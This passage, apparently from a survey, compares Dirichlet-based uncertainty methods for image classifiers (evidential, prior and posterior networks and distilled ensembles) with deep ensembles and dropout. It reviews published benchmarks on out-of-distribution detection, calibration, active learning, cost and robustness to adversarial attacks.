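Bootstrap distillation beat the distilled ensemble on all four sets but was about level with belief matching, which required training only one network. Distillation had a clearer advantage over belief matching on CIFAR-100, where the distilled ensemble scored 78.1% on SVHN and 76.6% on TinyImageNet, compared with 71.5% and 71.4% for belief matching. Accuracy was also much higher, at 65.0% for the distilled ensemble and 65.4% for bootstrap distillation, against 54.3% for belief matching. Distilled dropout had an AUROC of only 31.6% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

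Training 100 networks on 80% of the data takes about as much computation as 80 full training runs, not counting the student's training. Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 subsets and found that using more helped, particularly on CIFAR-100. They compared the student only with other networks that output a Dirichlet, not with the 100 models it imitated, so their results do not show how much performance the student lost in distillation.

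### A Dirichlet without a student

*Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, from April 2026, skips the student. It runs each new input through every member and calculates a Dirichlet from the mean p̄ₖ and variance vₖ of their predictions:

Sₖ = p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) / vₖ − 1

S is the average of these values over the classes, and αₖ = p̄ₖS. For the two invented sets of predictions, the formula gives precisions of 599 and 1.7, while maximum likelihood gives 900 and 3.4. Three members are too few to estimate the precision reliably. Refining the estimate by maximum likelihood slightly improved accuracy with five or ten members, but it often worsened the negative log-likelihood, and the paper did not adopt the refinement.

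The main test used DermaMNIST, a set of about 10,000 skin images in seven classes. The ensemble had 50 ResNet-18 networks, each trained for 20 epochs, for a total of 1,000 epochs, and it needs 50 forward passes for every prediction. Each evidential network trained for 30 epochs. All the classifiers could abstain on images with high Dirichlet variance, using a threshold chosen on separate data to give an error rate of about 10%.

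| Classifier | Accuracy on all 1,002 images (%) | Images kept | Accuracy on kept images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-based Dirichlet | 79.7 | 701 | 89.9 |
| Evidential, exponential output | 75.2 | 559 | 91.4 |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy | 76.1 | 634 | 91.3 |

The ensemble answered 142 more images than the exponential network and made 23 more errors, so most of the extra answers were right. Much of this advantage may come simply from averaging 50 classifiers. The test did not include the ensemble's entropy or mutual information as a score. With two classes, the variance of the fitted Dirichlet equals the variance of the members' predictions, so one could use that variance as the score without fitting a Dirichlet.

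### What the student inherits and loses

The student learns the ensemble's mistakes along with its correct predictions. If all the members make the same error with high confidence, their predictions lie close together and the student learns a narrow Dirichlet around the wrong answer.

It also loses the shape of the disagreement. The members' predictions may form two clusters or a crescent on the simplex, and a Dirichlet can represent neither well. Forward KL then spreads the Dirichlet over all the predictions. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales found that the CIFAR-10 student was consistently more uncertain than its ensemble on unfamiliar images. The extra uncertainty did not hurt the student's ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images, but they suggest it explains why the student did not fully retain the ensemble's calibration.

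The loss can be larger on images that were not used for distillation. Ryabinin and colleagues tested their ImageNet student on ImageNet-O, whose objects fall outside the 1,000 classes and are especially hard for classifiers to recognise as unfamiliar. With disagreement as the score, the AUROC was 62.7% for the ensemble, 62.9% for the proxy Dirichlets computed from its predictions, and 53.2% for the student. The proxy was expected to score close to the ensemble, because its precision comes from the same measure of disagreement. The targets therefore contained the useful information, but the student failed to predict it for new images.

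The translation student, which was trained on English, had a similar problem with French sentences. Using disagreement, it reached an AUROC of 60.1%, against 73.6% for the ensemble. Disagreement was still far more useful than entropy, which gave 15.9% for the student and 25.0% for the ensemble.

One reason is that members disagree less about images they trained on than about new ones, so the student trains on few examples of strong disagreement. Bootstrap distillation may reduce this problem, because each training image is new to about 20 of the 100 networks. In an experiment with three spiral-shaped classes, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales also found patches far from the data where the student's epistemic uncertainty was low but the ensemble's was not. They removed most of these patches by adding a ring of distant points to the distillation data, with the ensemble's predictions as targets.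 This again requires choosing unfamiliar inputs for training, as prior networks do.

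## How the methods compare with ensembles and dropout

Distilling an ensemble requires training the ensemble first, so it is worthwhile only if ensembles do better than a network trained directly on labels. In the papers that introduce evidential and prior networks, the new method usually beats dropout and sometimes beats a deep ensemble. But researchers who proposed none of these methods have generally found that ensembles do best on most tasks and that evidential networks often do worse than an ordinary softmax classifier.

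The broadest of these comparisons is the benchmark that Hofman and colleagues published with the *probly* package in November 2026. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with three runs per method. Ensembles had ten members, and dropout used 100 passes. The group did not invent the evidential methods, dropout or deep ensembles, but some members developed other methods in the benchmark. One of those members, Eyke Hüllermeier, also co-wrote the critiques by Bengs and colleagues.

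Most settings in the benchmark come from each method's original paper, so the evidential network is the 2018 version with its penalty on wrong classes, without the later corrections. The package also implements prior networks, but the benchmark includes no results for them.

### Accuracy

Averaging several networks makes predictions more accurate, but evidential training has no comparable effect. On CIFAR-10, ensembles made fewer errors than the reverse-KL prior network in the 2019 tests by Malinin and Gales, and fewer than Re-EDL in tests by Chen and colleagues. In the 2018 test by Sensoy and colleagues, however, the evidential network was more accurate than the ensemble and came within a percentage point of dropout's accuracy.

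Direct evidential training works less well with many classes. On CIFAR-100, Shen and colleagues found belief matching and the original evidential method less accurate than a student distilled from an ensemble. Even the student reached only 65.0%, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary network of Nandy and colleagues. One reason may be that Shen and colleagues, to make the comparison fair, gave every method the same base network, which compressed each image into only 12 features before sorting it into 100 classes. Density methods need a small feature space, but the other methods do not, so sharing this network may have lowered their accuracy.

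### Misclassified inputs

In selective prediction, a classifier may abstain on some inputs. Hofman and colleagues scored each method by the area under its accuracy-rejection curve, which is its accuracy on the inputs it does not reject, averaged over all rejection rates. The table gives this area in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 99.3 | 92.7 |
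| MC dropout | 99.0 | 92.1 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 99.7 | 93.5 |
| Original evidential method | 98.7 | 90.7 |
| Posterior network | 98.9 | 87.9 |
| Natural posterior network | 88.8 | – |

Because the values are close to 100%, the relative gaps are larger when expressed as errors. Averaged over rejection rates, the evidential network has an error rate of 9.3% on ImageNet, compared with 6.5% for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the rates are 1.3% and 0.3%.

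The width of the Dirichlet does not affect these results. The evidential network abstained based on its predictive entropy and the posterior network based on its highest class probability. Both measures depend only on the mean of the Dirichlet, so the shortfall comes from less accurate or less well-ordered class probabilities.

Prior networks have not been clearly better than other networks at detecting their own errors. The 2018 version roughly matched dropout on CIFAR-10, and Nandy and colleagues' reverse-KL network did worse than an ordinary network on CIFAR-100.

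*Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* compares the methods on 1,002 skin images. The 50-network ensemble gave 51 more correct answers than the evidential network trained with expected cross-entropy, but also 16 more wrong ones. Which method is more useful depends on how a clinic weighs the extra correct answers against the extra errors. The paper proposes the ensemble method, so this is not an independent test.

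### Near and far out-of-distribution inputs

For CIFAR-10, the benchmark's near OOD set is CIFAR-100, and the far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. For ImageNet, one near set contains classes that are especially easy to confuse with ImageNet's own. The other consists of 5,879 photographs that people checked individually to make sure they showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The far sets contain textures and photographs of plant and animal species.

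The next table gives the average AUROC in per cent. Temperature scaling, a calibration method studied by Guo and colleagues, divides all logits by a single number fitted after training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 87.4 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 80.3 |
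| MC dropout | 83.8 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Original evidential method | 86.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Posterior network | 83.7 | 88.7 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Natural posterior network | 25.6 | 22.0 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, the evidential network beats dropout on the near set and matches it on the far sets, where the evidential network's results varied by about two points between runs. Many papers offer better results than dropout as their main evidence, but that is weak evidence here because dropout does worse than the single ordinary network on both the near and far sets.

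On ImageNet, the evidential network does worse than every other method in the table except the posterior network, which does little better than chance. The posterior network has to estimate a separate density for each of the 1,000 classes from only 16 features. The natural posterior network again ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than images from the training classes. Shen and colleagues had found the same problem with CIFAR-10, so two groups have now failed to reproduce the natural posterior network's original results on photographs.

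Prior networks can outperform ensembles and dropout by a wide margin at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images when their OOD training images resemble the test images. But in the experiments of Nandy and colleagues, outlier exposure, which doesn't use a Dirichlet distribution, gained at least as much from the same training images. The lead also depends on prior networks training well, and judging by published scores, they often don't.

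### Conflicting scores for the same prior network

Four groups have published results for a reverse-KL prior network trained on CIFAR-10, and their scores differ enormously. The table shows per cent throughout.

| Source | OOD training images | Accuracy | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malinin and Gales (2019) | CIFAR-100 | 92.5 | AUROC 98.2 | AUROC 95.7 |
| Nandy and colleagues (2020) | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | – | AUROC 97.8 |
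| *Posterior Network* (2020) | random noise | 64.8 | AUPR 49.4 | – |
| Shen and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-100 | – | AUROC 72.6 | AUROC 74.0 |

The original comparison of I-EDL with other methods reprinted the third row. It therefore shows a prior network that classifies badly and barely detects house numbers, alongside dropout but without a deep ensemble for reference.

Chance is 50% for AUROC, but for AUPR it was probably about 32% here, the share of familiar images in the test. The prior network's AUPR of 49.4% was therefore better than chance, though much worse than the posterior network's 77.7%.

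The random noise probably explains part of the weak detection, since a network can recognise noise without learning anything about unfamiliar photographs. It is less likely to explain why accuracy was 64.8% rather than over 90%, because telling noise from photographs is easy and should interfere little with telling cats from trucks. The low accuracy suggests that the classifier itself trained badly.

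Shen and colleagues' results help distinguish between the explanations because they used real OOD images, as Malinin and Gales had, and still got poor scores. They traced the conflict to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using the mean and variance of the current training batch. When they removed it from a VGG16 and a ResNet, OOD detection improved. They do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that familiar and unfamiliar images produce different means and variances during training, while at test time the network applies the same stored averages to both.

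Their own training procedure may also have contributed. The loss fluctuated strongly because the familiar and unfamiliar images pulled the network in different directions, so they kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, which doesn't measure OOD detection.

The clearest sign of a training failure is a result on CIFAR-100. The prior network was trained with TinyImageNet as its OOD set, yet it detected TinyImageNet test images with an AUROC of only 61.6%. The original evidential method, which had seen no OOD images, scored 73.7%. An ideally trained prior network would detect the kind of image in its OOD training set, so the loss can't be responsible for a score this low. But anyone using the method still has to get the training to work, and several competent groups did not.

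### Scores and settings that reverse a ranking

Even with the networks fixed, the choice of uncertainty score can decide which method performs best. Hofman and colleagues tested this by scoring the same ensembles in several ways. The standard score, mutual information, compares entropies, while an alternative based on the zero-one loss compares how often the members and their average would be wrong. The epistemic part of the zero-one score is zero whenever all members agree on the most likely class, as they usually do even on unfamiliar images.

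On SVHN, switching to the zero-one score reduced the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 ensemble from 94.8% to 87.7%, and that of dropout from 89.8% to 63.3%. Averaged over the far sets, the ensemble fell from 92.8% to 84.5%, while the evidential network, which used vacuity, scored 89.0%. Using the zero-one score for the ensemble would therefore have ranked the evidential network above it, without any change to the networks.

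The ensemble does better with other scores. One score uses the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the difference between the largest and smallest entropy possible for class probabilities within those limits. With the same ten networks, this score raised the far AUROC from 92.8% to 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.0% to 82.8% on ImageNet.

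The strength of the penalty matters at least as much for evidential networks. In the *probly* benchmark, its weight rose to 1 on CIFAR-10, as in the original method. Shen and colleagues used 0.0001, and with that weight the original evidential method detected SVHN with an AUROC of 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the benchmark's ensemble on the same dataset. This suggests that the benchmark underestimates how well the evidential loss can work on small images, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that a well-tuned evidential network beats an ensemble. The gap on ImageNet is harder to explain by the penalty's weight, which was only 0.01 there.

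Results also vary widely from run to run. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of belief matching's AUROC on SVHN was 9.6 points over five runs, larger than the 6.6-point gap between belief matching and a distilled ensemble. For the posterior network on corrupted images, the standard deviation was 11.6 points. With only one run of each method, these networks could rank in almost any order.

### Calibration

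Calibration is easiest to judge when the true class probabilities are known. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, therefore used artificial data with two classes and two input features. Each class had its own distribution of distances from the origin, and the direction was random. They compared an evidential network, dropout, an ordinary ensemble and an ensemble with a modified loss. They also included a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which are Bayesian methods that do not use neural networks.

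All six methods were reasonably well calibrated wherever there was plenty of training data, and their probabilities moved closer to the true ones as the training set grew from 250 to 10,000 points. Grefsrud and colleagues didn't name a best method, because different calibration measures ranked the methods differently. They trained each type of network 20 times and kept the run that performed best on validation data, which may make unstable methods look better than they are.

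With many classes and little data, an evidential network can fail and still score well on the usual calibration measure. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* describes two networks that differ only in whether the penalty was phased in properly. One learned normally, but the other increased its evidence for all classes equally, so its predictions became uniform and its accuracy fell to chance.

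The collapsed network had a very low expected calibration error. With 100 classes, for example, it would give every prediction a confidence of 1% and be right 1% of the time, so its calibration error would be zero. Its vacuity would also be close to zero, because the total evidence is huge. Judged by these two numbers alone, the network would seem well calibrated and well informed. Comparing calibration errors is therefore not very informative without also comparing accuracy.

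### Inputs that drift away from the training data

The artificial data also show what happens as inputs move gradually outwards. In one of the two main datasets, the distance r of class 1 follows a gamma distribution with shape 5 and scale 2, and that of class 2 one with shape 3 and scale 6. Since the classes are equally common, the true odds of class 1 at distance r are

0.5625 · r² · exp(−r/3)

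| Distance r | True probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.02 |
| 80 | about 1 in 100 million |

Grefsrud and colleagues tested the methods at distances r of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. Even a training set of 10,000 points would on average contain less than one point beyond r = 80. They measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the predicted class probability. For a flat Dirichlet, this standard deviation is 0.29.

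The neural networks did not become more uncertain as the data became sparser. At both test distances, the ensembles and dropout had a standard deviation of about zero. The evidential network did too, except at the nearer distance on one dataset, where its uncertainty increased with the size of the training set. In the standard form, where every alpha is at least 1, a standard deviation near zero requires a great deal of evidence, so the network had assigned a lot of evidence to regions where it had seen no data. The two Bayesian methods that use no neural network were more uncertain far from the data, as they should be.

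Class 2 really is almost certain at these distances, but the neural networks had no data from which to learn this and would have extrapolated in some direction anyway. An extra experiment supports this interpretation. It gave both classes the same distribution, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Only the Dirichlet process mixture model remained uncertain far from the data.

In the same study, as training data increased, average uncertainty on ordinary test points fell or stayed level for the ensembles, dropout and the two Bayesian methods, but rose for the evidential network. The form of the loss probably explains the rise. With 250 points, a flexible network can fit nearly every label separately and produce plenty of evidence for each, but with 10,000 it must account for conflicting labels at similar inputs, and the penalty then removes most of the evidence. For example, the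 ideal output for a 60/40 split of labels is about Dir(1.36, 1), which is almost flat.

Results on photographs are more mixed. Shen and colleagues blurred CIFAR-100 test images, shuffled their pixels and changed their contrast. The prior network distinguished these images from the originals with an AUROC of 72.9%, compared with 68.4% for a distilled ensemble and 64.8% for belief matching. The original evidential method scored 50.5%, about chance. This is one of the few tests by another group in which a prior network performs best, although the comparison did not include an undistilled ensemble. The test also used a fixed set of corruptions, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty rises gradually as an image deteriorates.

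### Active learning

In active learning, the network's outputs determine which examples people label next. Epistemic uncertainty should be useful for this because it is supposed to mark the inputs the network could learn most from.

Hofman and colleagues tried this on two tabular datasets and on CIFAR-10. One tabular dataset describes capital letters in 26 classes, and the other contains artificial data in five classes. Each network started with a small random set of labelled examples. In each of 9 to 15 rounds, the method selected a fixed number of new examples, and the network was retrained from scratch. Margin sampling, a simple alternative, picks the inputs whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over all rounds. The last four methods selected examples by epistemic uncertainty.

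| Method | Letters | Artificial table | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, random choice | 93.4 | 87.5 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary network, margin sampling | 95.9 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96.0 | 78.3 | 84.3 |
| MC dropout | 96.2 | 65.5 | 81.7 |
| Original evidential method | 17.7 | 60.6 | 62.2 |
| Posterior network | 88.0 | 39.0 | 79.5 |

The evidential network did far worse than an ordinary network that chose its training examples at random. On letters, its accuracy was 17.7%. Bad choices can hardly be the main reason, because the first 1,000 labelled examples were random for every method and stayed in the training set. The network must have failed to learn from the labels it had. Pandey and colleagues found that evidential training breaks down when there are few examples, many classes and a strong penalty. Some single-network methods unrelated to evidential learning also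 failed on letters, so the settings may also have been unsuitable for this dataset.

On the artificial table, choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty was worse than choosing them at random for all four methods. Choosing by total uncertainty instead raised the ensemble's accuracy from 78.3% to 85.7% and dropout's from 65.5% to 82.2%. Hofman and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where extra labels help to place the boundary. On CIFAR-10, most of the ensemble's advantage came from averaging ten networks. Even with randomly chosen examples, it matched the ordinary network with margin sampling.

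### Costs

Evidential and prior networks need less computation at prediction time than ensembles or dropout because they make only one forward pass. In the *probly* benchmark, the ensemble needed ten passes and dropout needed 100. These passes can run in parallel, but that doesn't reduce the total computation.

The training costs are less one-sided. The table sets out what each method needs, with the benchmark's numbers for ensembles and dropout.

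| Method | Networks to train | Passes per prediction | OOD data | Main choices to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | no | penalty weight and schedule, output function, prior weight |
| Prior network | 1 | 1 | yes | OOD training set and its weight, target strength, architecture |
| Posterior network | 1 | 1, plus a density for each class | no | number of features, type of density |
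| MC dropout | 1 | 100 | no | dropout rate, number of passes |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 | no | number of members |

Hofman and colleagues report that training one CIFAR-10 network took about half an hour on a single graphics processor, while an ensemble-based method took about five hours. On ImageNet, where they started from pretrained networks, one network took about three hours and the ensemble-based method about 25 hours.

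Tuning can cancel out the training time that an evidential network saves over an ensemble. Testing four penalty weights with three runs each requires training 12 networks, which takes six hours on CIFAR-10, longer than training the whole ensemble. The members of an ensemble can all use the settings that already work for an ordinary classifier. The right penalty weight may also change with the task. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* divides the weight by the number of classes and raises it steadily throughout training to prevent the collapse it describes.

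Prior networks also need a second dataset. If batches from the two datasets are the same size, processing the second roughly doubles the computation per training step. Finding suitable images for it takes more effort than the added computation.

An evidential network still makes sense when predictions must be fast and someone can tune and test it on the task. But other methods also need only one pass, and some are simpler. Temperature scaling adds one number to a trained classifier, and on ImageNet it detected unfamiliar images better than the evidential network, by 5.3 points on the near sets and 6.0 on the far sets. Deep deterministic uncertainty keeps the ordinary softmax and fits a bell-shaped density to the features of each class, with spectral normalization to reduce feature collapse. On CIFAR-10, it reached 89.9% on the near set and 93.5% on the far sets, about the same as the ensemble.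 On ImageNet, it scored 79.8% on the far sets but only 68.1% on the near ones, below the evidential network's 73.5%.

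## Behaviour under adversarial attack

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input that people hardly notice but that is designed to mislead the network. If the attack changes the predicted label, the network's reported uncertainty may or may not rise enough to flag the change. An attacker can also target the uncertainty itself. Raising it could give the people who review doubtful cases too many to check, while lowering it could let an unfamiliar input through without review. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) gives medical and crowd-counting examples of attacks aimed only at the uncertainty.

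The first papers on evidential and prior networks reported that the networks' uncertainty estimates helped to flag adversarial attacks. These estimates became useless or misleading when another group attacked them directly.

### Early tests

Sensoy and colleagues attacked their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in one step, in whichever direction increases the network's loss. They left out the deep ensemble because its training had already included adversarial examples. On MNIST, dropout had the highest accuracy on the attacked images, but its wrong predictions were overconfident. The evidential network assigned high uncertainty to its wrong predictions on both datasets.

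This attack was not designed to avoid detection. It can increase the loss just by removing evidence for the correct class, which moves the output towards the flat Dirichlet and so raises the uncertainty. To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to create evidence for a wrong class, and the test did not show whether that was difficult.

Amini and colleagues ran a similar test on depth estimation. As the perturbation grew, every method made larger errors, and the evidential network's uncertainty rose too. They presented the test as a check on the uncertainty estimate, not as a defence against the strongest attacks.

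### Adversarial training of prior networks

Ordinary adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set with their correct labels. In 2019, Malinin and Gales generalised this for prior networks. They trained the network to predict the correct class for an attacked image, but with a wide Dirichlet. The attacked images replace the OOD training set in the reverse-KL loss:

E_in[KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(t¹⁰⁰))] + γ E_adv[KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(t¹))]

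Here t^β is the usual target for the correct class, with strength β. With ten classes, the targets are as follows.

| Input | Target | Mean for the correct class | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Dir(101, 1, …, 1) | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Attacked image | Dir(2, 1, …, 1) | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The attacked images were generated during training with the one-step method, and γ was set to 30. An image with a very small perturbation is close to clean images, so its ideal output lies between the clean and attacked targets. If an image is equally likely to be clean or attacked, the ideal evidence for its class is (100 + 30 · 1)/31, or about 4. The large γ puts this value much closer to the attacked target of 1 than to the clean target of 100.

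Malinin and Gales argued that a prior network is harder to fool because an attack has to satisfy more constraints. An attacker can deceive a detector based on a softmax classifier's confidence by producing the right differences between logits. A prior network's uncertainty also depends on the logits' absolute size, so the attacker must match that too. Training then lowers the evidence around clean images, which should leave fewer places where an attack can succeed. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the network has only ten logits, so the extra constraints may make the search harder without making it impossible.

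The detector was tested against attacks designed to evade it. Each attack was meant to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes while leaving the uncertainty unchanged. It could take up to 1,000 steps and alter each pixel value by up to 30 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

They measured the joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the prediction and escape detection. They set the detection threshold so that this rate equalled the share of clean images wrongly rejected. The maximum rate is 0.5, when every attack changes the prediction and the detector does no better than chance.

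On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate after 1,000 steps was 0.25 against the prior network and 0.5 against the other defences, ordinary adversarial training and dropout. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100, but attacks on the prior network still took much more computation than attacks on the other networks. Attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the prior network failed entirely on both datasets.

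A rate of 0.25 is still high for practical use. At the corresponding threshold, the detector rejects a quarter of clean images and a quarter of attacks get through. Malinin and Gales therefore claimed only that successful attacks require more computation.

The attack they reported also tried only to match the class probabilities and did not directly target the detector's score, mutual information, which depends on the precision S. They had also tried matching the whole Dirichlet, but this worked less well, perhaps because two narrow Dirichlets in different corners barely overlap, which makes the KL divergence between them hard to minimise. Matching the probabilities may be enough if the network keeps every wrong class near a concentration of 1, because a mean of 0.92 then requires an S of about 110. They left some of the strongest known attacks, which measure the size of a change differently,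 to future work.

### Attacking the uncertainty

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked four kinds of Dirichlet network: a posterior network, a prior network, a student distilled from an ensemble, and the original evidential network. Their multi-step attack could change each input only up to a limit called the attack radius. Uncertainty was a good guide to which predictions were correct on clean data, but it became much less reliable when the attack tried to change the predicted labels.

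They then checked whether differential entropy could distinguish the attacked images from clean ones. The table gives the AUPR in per cent for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 66.9 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| Prior network | 56.0 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 35.4 |
| Distilled ensemble | 60.5 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| Evidential network | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 42.5 |

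If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a random detector would score 50% and the lowest possible score is about 31%. At radius 4, the posterior network and the distilled ensemble were therefore more certain about nearly all the attacked images than about the clean ones, the opposite of what the one-step tests had suggested. This is probably because a strong attack on the label keeps adding evidence for the wrong class after the prediction has changed.

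A second set of attacks targeted the differential entropy rather than the label. Kopetzki and colleagues either raised the uncertainty of CIFAR-10 images to make them look unfamiliar, or lowered that of SVHN images to make them look familiar. The next table shows how well each network then separated the two datasets, again as AUPR in per cent.

| Network | No attack | CIFAR-10 attacked, radius 0.2 | CIFAR-10 attacked, radius 0.5 | SVHN attacked, radius 0.2 | SVHN attacked, radius 0.5 |
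|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 81.8 | 47.2 | 22.4 | 40.7 | 23.3 |
| Prior network | 54.4 | 30.0 | 17.9 | 30.7 | 19.5 |
| Distilled ensemble | 82.8 | 59.2 | 28.9 | 57.2 | 20.8 |
| Evidential network | 80.3 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 46.5 | 34.6 |

The paper describes the unfamiliar images as the positive group, but the scores fit a calculation with the familiar images as positives. With the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as positives and the 26,032 SVHN test images as negatives, chance is about 28% and the lowest possible AUPR is 15.4%, which is exactly the lowest score in the full results. At radius 0.5, most of the scores are below chance, so the attacks reversed the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images.

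The prior network's results are weak evidence of how well the 2019 defence works, because the loss printed in the paper is forward KL and the network was already much worse than the others without any attack.

On the motor measurements in Sensorless Drive, the posterior network seemed to recover under very strong attacks. When the attack tried to make unfamiliar inputs look familiar, the AUPR was 32.1% at radius 0.5 but 99.4% at radius 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that the network's density model explains the better scores at large radii. But every change allowed at radius 0.5 is also allowed at radius 4, so a perfect attack would be at least as effective at the larger radius. The attack algorithm must therefore have missed effective changes at radius 4.

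### What robust training changed

Kopetzki and colleagues retrained the networks with three kinds of altered input: attacks on the predicted label, attacks on the uncertainty estimate, and random noise. Retraining made all the networks more resistant to attacks on the label, but its effect on uncertainty was mixed.

To measure this without depending on one attack algorithm, they used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the network's most common answer. If the majority is large enough, provably no change to the input within a certain radius can alter that answer. Here the answer was whether an image was familiar or unfamiliar. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 / SVHN images that each network identified correctly with this guarantee, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

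| Network | Normal training | Label attacks | Uncertainty attacks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 23.6 / 99.3 | 22.2 / 99.4 | 30.3 / 94.9 | 63.3 / 93.4 |
| Prior network | 83.2 / 3.7 | 99.8 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 99.2 | 1.5 / 97.5 |
| Distilled ensemble | 63.7 / 27.9 | 49.0 / 45.4 | 37.1 / 81.5 | 68.6 / 86.3 |
| Evidential network | 53.2 / 54.9 | 29.4 / 96.6 | 38.6 / 77.9 | 58.9 / 92.9 |

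Training on attacks often made a network better on one dataset and worse on the other. The prior network was the extreme case. It classified almost every image as familiar after one kind of training and almost every image as unfamiliar after another. Training with random noise helped the other three networks on balance, but this test favours such training because the guarantee relies on noisy copies of each image.

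A guaranteed answer can also be wrong, because the guarantee covers only its stability. After normal training, the posterior network classified 74.9% of the CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, with a guarantee. With stronger noise (standard deviation 0.5), the figure was 100%, probably because the noise itself made every image look unfamiliar.

In the version published in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had only a minor effect, while median smoothing made the networks significantly more robust. Median smoothing runs many noisy copies of an input through the network and takes the median of the results. A small change to the input shifts the median only slightly, because the noisy copies of the original and changed inputs largely overlap. The method requires many forward passes per prediction, which removes the networks' main computational advantage over ensembles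 and dropout.

### Research since 2024

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) presents a more optimistic view of adversarial training, arguing that networks trained to resist attacks on their labels can also resist attacks on their uncertainty. Such training makes predictions less confident than the true class probabilities, which narrows the range of uncertainty values an attacker can produce. But this analysis concerns class probabilities, and in a Dirichlet network the precision S can change while those probabilities stay the same. This may be one reason why adversarial training helped less in the 2021 results.

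*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested a claim that Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust, and found that they too are highly susceptible to fairly simple attacks on the predicted label, on attack detection and on the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) points out that a network that withstands known attacks may still fail against stronger ones. It therefore combines uncertainty estimates with randomized smoothing to obtain robustness guarantees.

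Pandey and colleagues used the gradient sign method to attack an evidential network trained on CIFAR-100, and found that a stronger penalty on evidence for wrong classes gave attacked images higher vacuity. This alone does not show better detection, since a strong penalty also removes evidence from clean images. They also found that adversarial training was sensitive to the penalty's weight and could become ineffective. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) nevertheless pursues evidential adversarial training for classifiers that may abstain.

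Another approach checks whether the model's predictions disagree across several versions of the same input. An attacker calculates a perturbation for one exact image, so a harmless transformation of that image may change the prediction. *AEGIS* (2026) combines this kind of test with evidential learning, and argues that most such detectors rely on too few measures of instability and ignore whether the scene's content makes sense.

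How a detector combines the evidence from different versions is important. *Divide and Conquer* (2026), a method for detecting faked images and not small perturbations, compares two "views" of an image, one of its meaning and one of traces left by manipulation. It measures their conflict by multiplying the belief masses for different classes:

C = Σ bᵢ⁽¹⁾ bⱼ⁽²⁾, summed over all i ≠ j

The same formula could compare an image with a transformed copy. Suppose that the image gives a belief of 0.8 in "cat", the copy gives 0.8 in "dog", and each has an uncertainty mass of 0.2. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dempster's rule, which *Divide and Conquer* uses to merge the views, gives a combined uncertainty of

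u = u⁽¹⁾ u⁽²⁾ / (1 − C) = 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11

If both versions had supported "cat", the combined uncertainty would have been 0.04, so the conflict raises it to 0.11. But that is still lower than the 0.2 of either version alone, even though the two contradict each other. A detector that used only the combined uncertainty could therefore miss the attack, while one that also checked C would catch it. An attacker who knows the detector's transformations can try to find a change that fools the network on every transformed copy, so such detectors also need testing against attacks designed to evade them.
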